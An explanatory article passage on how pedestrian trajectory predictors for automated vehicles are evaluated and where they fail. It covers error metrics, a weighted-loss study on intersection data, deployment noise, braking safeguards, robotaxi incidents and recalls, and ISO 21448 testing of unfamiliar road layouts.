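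For example, suppose a model predicts that a pedestrian will clear the path of a car in the far lane in 5.0 seconds, and the car will arrive in 5.5 seconds. The predicted margin is half a second. If the pedestrian takes 1.1 seconds longer than predicted, they will still have 0.8 m of the car's path to cross when it arrives.

All four errors in the table have the same ADE and FDE. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) reports a similar problem with the paths that automated vehicles plan for themselves. Two paths could deviate from an expert driver's path by similar amounts, yet one could create a severe collision risk while the other was a safe alternative. Larger deviations tended to be more hazardous among the paths of a single planner, but the relationship was weaker across planners. FDE and the average error over five seconds matched the hazards better than the average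 over three seconds, because many failures appeared only after the vehicle had entered a conflict zone or the wrong lane.

Simple error measures may be enough where road users interact little, as on highways, according to *Measuring What Matters* (2025). At crossings, however, the pedestrian and the driver respond to each other. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes comparisons with recordings, such as ADE and FDE, from tests in which simulated road users react to each other. A recorded pedestrian's path is fixed, so the pedestrian can't step back if the car fails to slow down.

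Even with recordings, researchers could count two kinds of mistake separately. A missed conflict occurs when the model predicts that a person will stay out of the car's path but they enter it. A false conflict is the reverse. Both counts are necessary because a model that predicted everyone would step in front of the car would never miss a conflict but would be useless for driving.

False conflicts matter for safety too, since a car that brakes can be hit from behind. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo robotaxi that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). That robotaxi had a reason to stop, but a car that stops for a pedestrian who is not going to cross faces the same risk.

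### Training against large errors

In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) counted how often forecasts were off by more than 1 m. They used inD, a dataset of drone recordings of four intersections without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. Their experiments cover only one of these, a four-arm intersection near a park, where 2,099 pedestrians were recorded over 242 minutes. It has a zebra crossing and three areas where people often cross without one.

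The models used 1.6 seconds of a pedestrian's past movement to predict the next 2.4 seconds. Some also used four values showing which crossing area, if any, the pedestrian was in, and the time-to-collision with each of up to nine vehicles. Time-to-collision is the time until the vehicle and the pedestrian would collide if both kept their speed and heading.

The team also changed the training loss, so that errors above 1 m counted for 20% more. For an error e in one coordinate,

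$$\ell = \begin{cases} e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le 1\ \text{m} \\ 1.2\,e^2 & \text{if } |e| > 1\ \text{m}\end{cases}$$

An error of 1.5 m therefore adds 2.7 to the loss instead of 2.25. The table shows the results for 59,095 test samples.

| Model | ADE | FDE | ADE over 1 m | FDE over 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only, ordinary loss | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| Positions only, weighted loss | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 | 6,033 |
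| With vehicles and crossing areas, weighted loss | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 | 5,655 |

The last model's ADE was only 12% lower than the first model's, but it had 57% fewer samples with an ADE above 1 m. A small improvement in the average error can therefore come with a large drop in the number of badly wrong forecasts.

The best model had an average FDE of 0.49 m, but almost 10% of its forecasts ended more than 1 m from the person's true position, and those were off by 1.54 m on average. A planner that allowed a margin of 1 m, about twice the average error, would have left too little room in nearly one case in ten. If errors on two-lane crossings were spread in the same way around their average of 1.47 m, the equivalent margin would be about 3 m, the distance a person walks in 2.3 seconds.

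The extra information helped only when the network summarised it separately before combining it with the positions. When the team fed it directly into the simpler recurrent network, the ADE rose from 0.21 to 1.56 m. This may be because the team entered a time-to-collision of zero for each unused vehicle slot, the same value a car about to touch the pedestrian would have. The two networks also differ in size, so the cause is uncertain.

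Time-to-collision also gives no warning until a pedestrian steps off the kerb, although a driver most needs a forecast before then. A person standing at the kerb is not on a collision course with any car that stays in its lane.

The reduction in large errors is less certain than the number of samples suggests, because a new sample begins every 0.2 seconds and one badly predicted walk can produce many large errors. The test set contains at most about 420 people, and the 107 worst samples may come from just a few of them. The researchers describe no separate validation set, so they may have chosen the 1 m threshold and the 20% penalty using the test walks. They also didn't include a constant-velocity baseline.

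Avineri and colleagues describe the 1 m limit as a practical tolerance, not a proven boundary between safe and unsafe forecasts. Their loss function penalises errors towards the road and away from it equally. Every test walk took place at the intersection used for training, so the results provide little evidence of how well the predictor would work on a new road layout. The team drew the crossing areas by hand, so someone would have to draw them again at each new site.

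### A predictor in a real driving system

Test recordings usually contain cleaner positions than a moving car's sensors provide. Uhlemann and colleagues ran into this problem when they installed their Snapshot predictor in an automated vehicle. At first its forecasts were inconsistent because the detector placed pedestrians slightly differently from moment to moment.

Small position errors can have a large effect on a forecast. Snapshot receives ten positions a second. If two successive positions are each off by 5 cm in opposite directions, the apparent walking speed is wrong by 1 m/s, and a constant-velocity forecast based on them would be 5 m off after five seconds. A network can reduce the effect by using more of the positions, but it has to learn how noisy they are.

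Uhlemann's team added a little random noise to the positions during training, which improved the forecasts considerably. The vehicle could then reliably predict both standing and walking pedestrians, although the model was sometimes "more conservative" when people crossed the road. The team suspects that misplaced detections affected the predicted walking speeds and suggests matching the training noise to the detector's actual error.

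It is unclear whether "conservative" forecasts were safer. If the model underestimated walking speed, a car would wait too long for someone leaving its path, but the model might also predict that someone entering the path would arrive later than they actually would. The team shows one example of an intersection and gives no error figures or braking measurements from the road tests.

Snapshot also has to work when a pedestrian has just come into view. At a two-lane crossing, a car stopped in the near lane can hide someone from a driver in the far lane. With the lane dimensions used above, the person takes one second to walk the 1.3 m from the edge of the stopped car to the path of the moving one. A version of Snapshot trained only on full one-second histories had an average error of up to 2.14 m when it received fewer positions. After further training with some positions removed, the error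 was 0.617 m with two positions.

Snapshot was fast enough to keep up with new position data, which arrived every 100 milliseconds. It took about 9 milliseconds to predict the paths of 128 pedestrians on a data-centre graphics card.

### What stands between a bad forecast and a collision

The first safeguard is to keep making new forecasts. If a car at 30 km/h is five seconds from a crossing and updates its forecast every 0.4 seconds, it makes nine more forecasts before its last chance to brake hard. Errors caused by a noisy detection or a brief change of pace will often disappear by then.

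New forecasts help much less if the model makes the same mistake each time. The model in the earlier example, which always predicts that people will stop after one lane, does not place the person in the far-lane car's path until they are already there. Suppose that car is travelling at 30 km/h and would reach the crossing when the person is halfway across its path. The car is 8 m away when the person enters the path. If it starts to react then, it will still be moving at 17 km/h when it hits them. A car travelling at 50 km/h would hit them at 39 km/h. Nobody has shown that GIMO or DiVR makes this exact mistake, but both had sizeable errors on two-lane roads even in the first half of the forecast.

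A second forecast from the simple constant-velocity formula could catch this mistake. The person in the example walks steadily, so the formula would predict from the kerb onwards that they will enter the far lane. The car could slow down whenever the network or the formula predicts a conflict. It would then brake unnecessarily for some people who are about to stop at the kerb, and it would still miss a person who suddenly starts walking when neither forecast predicted it.

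Planners can also leave a margin of time or distance around each forecast, or slow down before a crossing regardless of the forecast. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens a hard stop from 23 to 10 m. It also makes the car less dependent on the last seconds of the forecast, which are the hardest to get right.

Emergency braking is the last safeguard. It usually uses the current positions and speeds of nearby objects and projects their movement only a very short time ahead, so it can work even if the five-second forecast is wrong. But it cannot shorten the vehicle's stopping distance. It also depends on detecting the pedestrian, and may share sensors with the rest of the driving system.

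In August 2026, a two-year-old fell while crossing a street with her father in Noe Valley, San Francisco. He says a Waymo robotaxi stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of her and nearly ran her over, while Waymo says the car would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). No trajectory predictor can be expected to forecast a fall several seconds ahead, so a car needs enough room to stop even when its forecast was reasonable.

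### Crashes, recalls and investigations

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 involved a failed pedestrian forecast on a multi-lane road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. An Uber test vehicle struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The car approached in the right lane at 45 mph (72 km/h) under automated control, according to the NTSB's case summary.

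The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she had not yet entered the car's lane. The software then reclassified her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path (Fortune, 2019, citing the NTSB's findings). It recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely (KPBS, 2019).

At a steady 72 km/h, the car would have been 112 m away at the first detection, just far enough for a gentle stop under the assumptions above. At 1.2 seconds before impact it would have been 24 m away, and even with hard braking it would have hit the pedestrian at about 55 km/h. The NTSB also found that Uber had not designed the system to consider jaywalking pedestrians. That omission and the changing classifications could have caused the same failure on a single-lane road, so the crash is not evidence about the effect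 of a second lane.

No current US recall or investigation appears to attribute a collision at a multi-lane crossing to a pedestrian forecast. One recent recall involved prediction, but of another car's movement. Zoox filed that recall after one of its unoccupied robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas in April 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, states that above 40 mph the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour. Zoox filed another recall after an e-scooter rider hit one of its stopped robotaxis in San Francisco in May 2025. The rider fell beside the robotaxi, which then started to move, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*.

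In November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether Waymo's robotaxis were still passing stopped school buses after a 2025 software recall meant to prevent it (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Children may cross near a stopped bus, but a car can illegally pass the bus even if it correctly predicts where they will walk.

A man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police statements reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The first collision put him in the Waymo's way, so the case is not a test of how well a model predicts people walking across two lanes.

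### Assessing a road layout absent from the data

Developers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A developer that has tested a pedestrian predictor only on single-lane roads could exclude two-lane crossings from this domain until there is evidence that the vehicle can handle them. The vehicle would then have to recognise such crossings from its map or sensors and avoid them, which may be impractical in a city.

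Regulators can also narrow the permitted domain. California banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, and the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The same month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). "Freeways" was therefore too broad a description of the domain, because the software handled closed lanes badly. Similarly, "urban streets" would be too broad if a predictor had learned only from single-lane streets.

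The ISO 21448 standard, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. A predictor that runs correctly but gives a bad forecast on a wide road falls under this standard, not ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

The standard groups driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A dangerous two-lane crossing is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone considers the effect of the second lane. Developers can then study what triggers the bad forecast, estimate the possible harm and change the system. They might add training data, lower the car's speed near such crossings or exclude them from the domain. They then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to look for other unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through road tests and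 monitoring after release.

ISO 21448 does not set a maximum ADE or FDE. A developer has to show how forecast errors affect the whole vehicle, including its planner and brakes. An average error of 1.5 m could be acceptable in a car that always approaches crossings slowly, and a smaller error could be unacceptable in one that drives faster and leaves little margin.

Developers can still miss the problem in whole-vehicle tests if they combine the results from all roads. Suppose 5% of the crossings a car encounters have two lanes, and it makes a dangerous mistake at 2% of those but at only 0.1% of the others. Its overall rate is 0.195%, although two-lane crossings account for just over half of the mistakes. Reporting the two kinds of crossing separately would show the difference.

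The number of tests needed on the new layout is also easy to underestimate. If a vehicle completes n independent crossings without a dangerous mistake, the highest mistake rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a vehicle handled 300 two-lane crossings without a mistake, developers could say with this confidence that its mistake rate at such crossings is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 crossings without a mistake. Crossings on single-lane roads would count towards these totals only if there were good reason to think that the vehicle makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of road. Repeated tests at one two-lane crossing would be weak evidence about others, because they would not be independent examples of the layout.

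### Warnings from the roadside

Roadside sensors avoid part of this problem because they always observe the same crossing. Their operators can train a predictor on recordings of that crossing, so it is always used on the same number of lanes it was trained on. The hand-drawn crossing areas used by Avineri and colleagues would also be less of a drawback, since someone would need to draw them only once.

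A roadside system could warn approaching vehicles about a pedestrian hidden behind a stopped car, or keep traffic waiting at a red light until everyone has crossed. For the traffic light, detecting whether someone is still in the road is safer than predicting when they will leave it. If the predicted time were 1.1 seconds too early, a controller relying on it could give cars a green light while a person walking at 1.3 m/s was still about 1.4 m from the far kerb.
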